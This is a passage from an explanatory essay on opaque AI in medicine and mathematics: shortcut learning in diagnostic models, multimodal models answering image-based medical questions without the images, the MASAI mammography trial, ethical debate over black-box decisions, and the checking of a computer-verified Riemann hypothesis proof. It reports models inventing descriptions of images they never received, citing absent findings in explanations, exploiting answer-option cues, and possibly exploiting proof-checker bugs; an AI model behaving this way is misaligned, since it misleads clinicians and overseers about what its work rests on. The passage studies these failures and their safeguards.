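Model B is right when the mark agrees with the patch and the patch gives the right diagnosis. It is also right when the mark disagrees with the patch and the patch gives the wrong diagnosis, because the two errors cancel. The next table uses an assumed accuracy of 90 per cent for Model A at every hospital.

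| Share of images in which mark and patch agree | Model A (patch) | Model B (mark) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 70% | 90% | 66% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 34% |

If a second hospital uses its portable machine regardless of how ill people are, *q* might be around 50 per cent, and model B would do no better than a coin toss. In the last row, the mark appears mostly on patients without a patch, so the model does worse than chance. Sending asthmatic patients home has a similar effect, because asthma was a sign that a patient would get good treatment, and patients who are sent home miss that treatment.

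The row for 99 per cent shows why rare exceptions to the link are easy to overlook. On 1,000 test images, the models' scores differ by less than one point, which could easily be chance. But the models disagree on about ten images, and A is right on about nine of those. Researchers who suspect a shortcut can learn more from those ten images than from the other 990. If the test set has no such images, they can try to make some.

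### Signals that doctors cannot see

A radiologist could spot a mark in the corner of an image and tell the model's developers to ignore it, but some signals are invisible to people. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which human experts cannot do. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the mix of diseases gave 0.61, so neither of these obvious explanations accounted for the networks' performance. The networks could still recognise race from different parts of the body and from images with much of the fine or coarse detail filtered out. The researchers could not say what the networks were detecting.

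Experts' failure to recognise a signal is weak evidence that the signal is spurious, just as professional Go players' surprise at move 37 was weak evidence that the move was bad. The signal for race also worked at other hospitals, which a mark left by one hospital's scanner would not do. But the link between race and a recorded diagnosis depends on who can get to a doctor, who gets a scan and whose illness the doctor recognises, all of which vary from place to place. A model could therefore identify race equally well everywhere and still predict disease less accurately in some places because it uses race.

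Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this concern in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using six collections of chest X-rays and images of skin and eyes. They found that models use demographic signals when they classify disease. Technical corrections could close the gaps in error rates between patient groups in the original data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new data. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in the new settings. Because this comparison measured gaps between groups, it does not show how much overall accuracy a model loses by using race.

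Researchers can distinguish a real signal from a shortcut by separating the suspected proxy from the disease. They can test the model at hospitals where the two are related differently. Adding hospitals with the same pattern does not help. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals, and a 79th that also rushed asthmatic patients into intensive care would have confirmed the asthma rule. Researchers can also edit the proxy out of an image to check that the diagnosis stays the same, or remove the cause and keep the proxy. If a model still diagnoses pneumonia after someone has cropped out the lungs, it is relying on something else in the image. If a signal holds up in these tests, and especially if someone finds a biological reason for it, doctors have good grounds to use it even though they cannot see it themselves. A model that helps choose treatments also needs a trial with patients, as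 some diagnostic systems have had.

The same detail can be a legitimate signal in one case and a shortcut in another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *MedQA-MM* that a chest tube in an X-ray may be what one question asks about, while in another question it might only show that doctors had already found and treated the problem.

### Medical questions without the pictures

Newer models that handle both text and images often score well on published medical quizzes. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models on quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question gives a short case history, one or more images and several possible answers. The researchers ran the questions with and without the images, then did the same with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without seeing the images.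 The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | JAMA, with / without images | NEJM, with / without images | 175 image-dependent questions, with / without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 / 74.9 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.5 / 78.4 | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
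| GPT-4o | 69.9 / 68.9 | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2 / 32.6 | 33.2 / 25.3 | not reported |

The JAMA results are less damning than they seem, because clinicians judged that most of the questions can be answered from the text, so a good doctor might also manage without the image. The results on the 175 image-dependent questions are harder to excuse. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, and four of the five models with reported scores did well above that without images, even though the text of a question might only ask for the diagnosis. GPT-4o scored lowest because it usually refused to answer, as a doctor should when the scan is missing.

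Changing the answer options helped to locate the shortcut. When the researchers shuffled them, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent, only ten questions fewer, and its score with images rose slightly. Replacing all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions had a much larger effect. GPT-5's score fell to 20 per cent without images, the level of chance, but rose to 90.9 per cent with them because the wrong options no longer fitted the picture. Its success without images had evidently depended on the original set of options. It may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnoses question writers tend to put together.

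In another test, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 questions but swapped each image for one that made a previously wrong option correct. A model that read the new image properly should have changed its answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, so shortcuts may not explain the whole fall.

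They also read the models' explanations and found that some explanations for correct answers cited findings that were not in the image, or described images the model had never received. They give examples but no overall rate, so it is unclear how common this was. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini on samples from two benchmarks.

Text-only questions have a similar weakness. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an experiment in which Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" in 68 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 26.5 for Claude 3.5, but only 8.8 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. Rejecting every specific diagnosis is probably harder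 for people too, so the drops probably reflect both a harder task and the loss of a familiar answer. The large differences between models still suggest that some relied on familiar answers much more than others.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

Models tested in 2026 still answered many image questions without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images or videos, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal scores on average, and more on the medical benchmarks than on the others. In September, Wang and colleagues reported results on 7,706 medical questions from six datasets. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3 per cent with everything available and about 61.6 per cent without the image, so it kept 84 per cent of its score. GPT-5 had kept almost exactly the same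 share on the NEJM questions a year earlier, although the questions were different.

Gemini 3 Pro seems to get more from the images than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Asadi and colleagues' counts for three benchmarks imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 71 to 75 per cent of its score without images, whereas Gemini 3 Pro kept 47 to 55 per cent while scoring higher with them. When Wang and colleagues edited the answer options so that the right one no longer stood out by being longer or more specific, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average across 17 model configurations, and the models chose the edited wrong options more often. GPT-5.4 lost 1.4 points or less when they removed two other clues in the wording, and almost nothing when they erased arrows and circles from the images. GPT-5.4 was the newest model they tested, so these results don't show whether more recent models rely on these clues.

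Much of the fault lies in the benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It is a real version of model B from the scanner example, because it answers from clues in the wording of the questions without seeing a lung. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain scans, shows how hard it is to remove such clues. Its makers balanced the answers and thinned out the repetitive questions, yet a text-only approach still scored 49.4 per cent, against 39.5 for chance. Clinicians who answered a sample of 100 questions averaged 48.9.

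Another remedy is to discard every question that a model can answer without the image. When Asadi and colleagues did this, only about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks remained, and GPT-5.1's score on one of them, a test about microscope images, dropped from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. But low scores on such a filtered test exaggerate how little a model uses the images. The questions have five options, so random guessing on an unfiltered test would score about 20 per cent, which is higher than GPT-5.1's filtered score. The filter removes questions the model guessed correctly by luck as well as those whose text gives away the answer, and the remaining questions are weighted towards ones whose text points to the wrong answer.

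Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. On MedQA's 1,273 questions, OpenAI's o1 gave 63 answers that did not match the official key. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) traced those 63 questions to their original sources and found that 14 had lost a figure needed to answer them and 12 were ambiguous. The model flagged none of these flaws, and the later GPT-5.2 flagged only a few. But the paper checked only the answers marked wrong. If o1 guessed correctly on other questions with missing figures, the benchmark counted those guesses as medical knowledge.

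High scores can also hide differences between models that appear when questions are messier. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), five of seven models scored 97.5 per cent on ordinary questions, and the test could not distinguish GPT-5 from a model with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers added noise, an index of how well the models extracted the relevant information ranged from 0.64 to 4.98. The index also rewards brevity, so the nearly eightfold range does not mean one model made eight times as many medical errors.

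In clinics, images sometimes go missing, for example when an upload fails. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images of five kinds, 200 times for each kind. It often said that nothing was wrong or gave no diagnosis, but most of its answers named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. The team reports that one safeguard worked in a system for reading heart images. Software compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image, and treated a close match as a warning. The system stopped inventing images, and its diagnoses remained as accurate as before.

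## Diagnostic systems with good test results and no explanation

Medical quizzes give a model a tidy case summary and a short list of answers, and a model can exploit both. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test in *Science* that is closer to a real consultation. Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, said, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

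### Simulated patients

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains how the test works. A doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the published case doesn't mention a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because "not available" would reveal that the test was irrelevant. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the treatment would stay largely the same.

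MAI-DxO has an existing language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, another picks tests to tell them apart, and a "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check for errors. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, describes a patient who had been falling over for months, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the panel, investigated nerve disease and settled on a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach-bypass operation and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

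According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the published diagnosis in 83 per cent of the difficult cases. Doctors found it in 22 per cent, or 36 per cent when they could consult textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors scored 47 per cent.

A reader can follow the five doctors' debate, but a single opaque network writes all of it, and the reasoning it writes may not be what produced the answer. In the 2025 tests, the panel raised the score of OpenAI's o3 model from 78.6 to 79.9 per cent and cut the estimated cost from $7,850 to $2,397 a case. The panel added 11 points on average across models from several companies, but most of o3's diagnostic skill was already in the underlying model, where nobody can read it. This hardly matters for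 the patient with scurvy, because a doctor can trust the vitamin C result without trusting the debate.

The comparison with doctors favors the system in some ways. Microsoft tested generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would probably call in specialists for such patients. The journal's cases are also all difficult ones with a settled diagnosis, so the results don't show much about how often MAI-DxO would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. The Gatekeeper has the right diagnosis when it makes up results, so its replies could contain hints, but doctors who reviewed 508 of them found none that gave the diagnosis away. The older cases may have been in the models' training data, so the team held back the 56 newest ones for a final test.

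A simulated patient cannot recover or die, so the scores don't show whether anyone would be healthier. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) finds the same limit in most studies that compare AI systems with doctors. Microsoft plans to let patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston use MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments.

### A trial with 106,000 women

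Breast screening already has stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, so radiologists could see where to look but not what had raised the score.

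Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures in the first row come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for doctors.

| Outcome | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
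| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They matter because a program could find more cancers by picking up harmless ones while still missing as many dangerous ones. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support must not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, just within that limit.

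Lund University, which ran the trial, stresses the 12 per cent fall from 93 cancers to 82 in its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The gain in sensitivity is better supported, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

Like the trial that the pneumonia researchers had suggested, MASAI followed patients whose care depended on the program. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours, so it doesn't show that AI support saves lives. A radiologist also looked at every image, so the trial did not test the program alone. Within those limits, it gives a health service good reason to use the program without requiring anyone to explain its scores.

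### The lithium argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that doctors should treat an accurate model as they have treated some drugs, relying on evidence that it works even if no one can explain why. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it works, and doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, more patients will get the wrong diagnosis.

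London also doubts that explanations in medicine deserve so much trust, since knowledge of how diseases work is often incomplete. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The reasoning was clear and plausible, because such heartbeats can precede sudden death, but a large randomised trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

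The analogy is weaker than it looks because the only thing psychiatrists can't explain about lithium is how it affects mood. They know what the substance is, can measure how much is in the blood, and can stop giving it if the patient becomes ill. They can also explain why they prescribed it, because the patient has bipolar disorder and lithium helped people with that disorder in trials. But when a program says a patient has a rare disease without giving reasons, the doctor isn't told what links that patient to the diagnosis.

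In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give London's position a basis in the theory of knowledge. They argue, as reliabilists, that doctors can justifiably believe a reliable algorithm's results even if nobody can follow how it reaches them. They judge reliability partly by the algorithm's record, but also by whether developers have checked the software against known results, whether it stays accurate when conditions vary slightly, and whether experts built it on sound knowledge. They add that transparency does not end the need for trust, because if a second program explains the first one's results, doctors need grounds for believing the explanation too.

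Under Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism, a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable program's prediction, but that does not settle what the doctor should do. For example, a program might correctly predict that an operation has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the patient would still have to decide whether that chance is worth the pain.

### What a clean record proves

The reliability of a system is something people can estimate, and statistics sets a limit on how much they can conclude from a record without failures. Suppose that a system fails on a share *p* of cases and that the cases are independent. It gets any one case right with probability 1 − p, so it gets *n* in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time.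 The largest value that remains solves this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

If a program reads 300 scans without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A program that fails once in 100 cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of reading all 300 correctly. A hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year therefore cannot rule out 200 mistakes a year on this evidence. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the program would have to read 30,000 scans without a mistake.

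The bound also applies only to the average over the whole mix of patients. If six of the 300 had an unusual lung condition, six correct readings are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent in such patients. (This figure comes from the exact equation because 3/n is a poor approximation for so few cases.) Testing several programs and picking the best causes a different problem. If a company tries 20 programs that each fail on average once in 100 cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will read all 300 scans correctly. Advertising that program's perfect score could mislead customers even though the score is accurate.

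The derivation assumes that *p* is the same for future cases as for the tested ones. KataGo's wins against ordinary opponents put no useful limit on how often it would lose to someone building loops. The test must also reveal failures when they occur. If a program clears a woman who has breast cancer, the hospital may count the case as a success until a doctor finds the tumour a year later.

### Why a model is harder to test than a drug

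A lithium tablet contains the same substance years after its trial, but a diagnostic program may soon change. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1 per cent for the older one. Both gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but under MASAI's rules it would change which women's mammograms get a second reader, and the trial did not test the effect of that change.

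Even if the software stays fixed, a hospital may replace its scanners or start to see different patients. Sánchez describes a sepsis alarm from Epic, a maker of hospital records software. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Staff saw one alert at a time, so they could not work out how often the alarm was wrong overall.

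The sepsis alarm is a better argument for testing than for explanation. London requires evidence that a system works, and the hospitals had no independent evidence that the alarm did. Even with an explanation of each alert, doctors would not have learned about the patients for whom there was no alert. A drug's effects can also change while its chemistry stays the same, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and older patients may react differently from those in the trial. But a model's results can go out of date faster and less noticeably than a drug's. Hospitals can address this by testing the model on their own patients before they use it and again after each update.

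### Whether an explanation would help the doctor

A doctor who receives an opaque result has to decide whether to believe it, and doctors are often bad at this. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have gained so little from the model because they used it poorly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

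Doctors can also trust AI too much. In another experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The effect may be smaller in a clinic, because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

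An explanation would be valuable if it helped doctors tell good advice from bad, but Sánchez doubts that the usual kind does. Most explanation tools, such as those that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, produce an approximate explanation after the model has given its answer. Different tools can contradict each other about the same prediction. A convincing picture may make doctors trust the model more without helping them spot its mistakes.

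Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, therefore wants developers to stop explaining opaque models and build readable ones. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that this usually doesn't require giving up accuracy, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. If that is right, developers seldom face London's choice between accuracy and explanation. The pneumonia model with a graph for each finding supports Rudin's claim, since it was at least as accurate as the opaque methods its makers compared it with.

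Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, a team that includes Rudin, tried to simplify Mirai, an opaque model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. Their *AsymMirai* (2024) bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breast, which a radiologist can inspect. Its AUC for cancer within a year was 0.79, against 0.84 for Mirai. Some hospitals might accept the lower performance for a model they can check, but London's question about whether that trade is worthwhile still applies.

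Doctors who work with such systems want different things from an explanation. In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues report that intensive-care and emergency doctors wanted to know which of a patient's findings had driven a prediction, largely so that they could justify their own decisions, and when the model was likely to be wrong. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed clinicians who already used a sepsis system and found that they had come to trust it without understanding much about machine learning. These clinicians relied on their experience with the system, expert endorsement and evidence that it had been accurate, which are close to the grounds that Durán and Jongsma recommend. Neither study shows that the doctors' trust was well placed.

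### What doctors owe their patients

The philosopher Berman Chan thinks this debate leaves out the patient. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), Chan argues that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, and rejects London's comparison with unexplained drugs. Chan holds that patients need to know the reasons for a decision about their own bodies in order to take part in it, whether or not they have a legal right to an explanation. Chan would allow doctors to use opaque systems for patients in desperate situations. For other patients, doctors could use one only when they can confirm for themselves that its output is right, much as a writer does with a spellchecker.

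MAI-DxO's scurvy diagnosis would pass this test, because a doctor can order the vitamin C test and show the patient the result. MASAI is a harder case. Radiologists can look at an area the program marks, but they cannot confirm that a woman with a score of 4 needs only one reader. Under a strict reading of Chan's rule, the hospital should go back to two readers for everyone. In the trial, two readers without AI found about 74 of every 100 cancers, and readers with AI support found about 80. A doctor could explain this to a woman in a minute without knowing how the program works, and many women would probably find that answer respectful.

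The co-pilot rule also depends on doctors keeping the skill to check the program. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a doctor's confirmation will be a weaker check each year that the program is in use.

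### Human judgement is opaque too

Nobody can inspect the network of brain cells that leads a radiologist to call a shadow suspicious. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of AI compare it with an imaginary human who knows and reports the true causes of each decision. People are unaware of many influences on their judgement, and the reasons they sincerely give often had little to do with what they decided. We ordinarily accept explanations in terms of what a person believed and wanted, without a description of the brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of this kind should be enough for machines too.

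The argument works against anyone who would ban a program for being opaque but leave the decision to unexplained human intuition. Doctors may also treat advice from AI and human experts similarly. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh nevertheless defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), arguing that some situations, such as automated driving, require more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason to agree is that an ordinary explanation relies on the machine making familiar kinds of mistakes. If a tired radiologist misses a faint shadow, colleagues understand the mistake and know when to expect another. But describing KataGo's aims and beliefs would not have helped anyone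 predict its trouble with loops.

Screening programmes use two radiologists because one often notices what the other missed. A second copy of the same AI system wouldn't provide this check, because it would give the same image the same score. A flaw in a popular system may also affect patients in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas a radiologist's mistakes affect only their own patients.

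On the other hand, researchers can run a program on 100,000 old mammograms, which no radiologist could read under test conditions, and its maker can correct a mistake everywhere at once. Hospitals should therefore demand much more testing of a program than of a new doctor. The argument for also demanding an explanation is strongest for patients who are rare even in a large test, such as the six with an unusual lung condition. A doctor who can see what the program relied on may notice a mistake that so few cases would not reveal.

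## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read

A hospital can test a diagnostic program on 100,000 old scans and still not know how it will do on the next patient. Mathematicians use proofs to show that a statement holds in every case, even when there are infinitely many. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, is now proved. But the proof was about 17 million lines of code, and nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

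### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. Below one million, it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

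√x × ln x / (8π)

For one million, this comes to about 550. A computer can easily count the primes below a million, but the bound also holds for numbers with thousands of digits, where counting is infeasible.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, the terms add up to about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered the link that makes facts about ζ also facts about primes, and Dunn (2026) explains it in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^−s), for each prime p.

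Riemann let s be a complex number, a point on a plane whose horizontal coordinate is called its "real part". The sum settles on a value only when the real part is above 1, but the function extends smoothly in exactly one way to the rest of the plane except s = 1, where it becomes infinite. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

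Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) counts 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results that serve as steps). The code has almost no comments. Alpöge's note said that a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long and too bad to publish. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later said this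 number was a joke and the real length is about 60,000 pages.

The note only sketches the idea. An older argument, Stepanov's method, proves a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, as x² vanishes twice at 0. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step, which imitates Stepanov's method using a long chain of "theta lifts". These carry certain highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. He writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

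Few people could master the whole proof quickly, because it draws on so many subjects. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, uses software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 of these fields, more than any of the other four proofs, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps join different fields. These figures are rough, because the software relied on the names of files and results to sort the steps.

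### How a computer checks a proof

A Lean proof consists of small steps, each applying a fixed logical rule to earlier results. Suppose one lemma is that every multiple of 4 is even, and another is that 12 is a multiple of 4. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step, will accept the conclusion that 12 is even. If the second lemma were instead that 16 is a multiple of 4, the kernel would reject the step to that conclusion, even though the lemma is true. The rest of Lean is much larger and includes tools that search for proofs. Those tools can make mistakes without letting a false theorem through, because everything they produce has to pass the kernel. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, says in the talk *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with other programs.

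Formal verification uses a computer to check that each step of a proof follows from stated axioms and rules. The work is tedious, but computers do it fast. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes on a large machine.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.) Their statement applies four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote eight days before the release. Each criterion excludes a different kind of error.

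First, the formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Otherwise, the proof could be valid but prove the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous. For example, a "Riemann hypothesis" that covered only zeros with a real part above 1 would be easy to prove, since there are none.

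OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did. It is much easier to check that Alpöge's proof proves the right statement, because it uses a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and had been vetted by experts in Lean and in number theory. It defines the hypothesis as the statement that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

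Second, the code must compile, meaning that Lean can process every file and turn the collection into a complete proof. This rules out missing files and steps that Lean cannot interpret. Compiling a large proof can be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile an earlier Anthropic proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people have compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same export file.

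Third, the compiled code must prove the agreed statement. Deliberately or by mistake, code could define a function that never equals zero, name it zeta, and then prove the "Riemann hypothesis" in one line. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs then compared that statement and its underlying definitions with those in Alpöge's code. Code could also add the hypothesis as an axiom, but Sutherland's checks show that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

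The fourth criterion is that the proof must be valid, not just accepted because of a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean has had such a bug, and an AI model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit another. Volunteers therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an inert data file, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

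Some of the slower runs had not finished by the morning of 22 November, according to Maier. No check had rejected the proof, and later runs on a shorter version made up for the unfinished ones.

### Why the strange route matters less here

Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37. Both surprised experts, but the checkers examined every step of Alpöge's proof, while AlphaGo's win didn't show that move 37 was a good move. Unlike a diagnostic program, a theorem has no untested cases, so no distribution shift can make it false.

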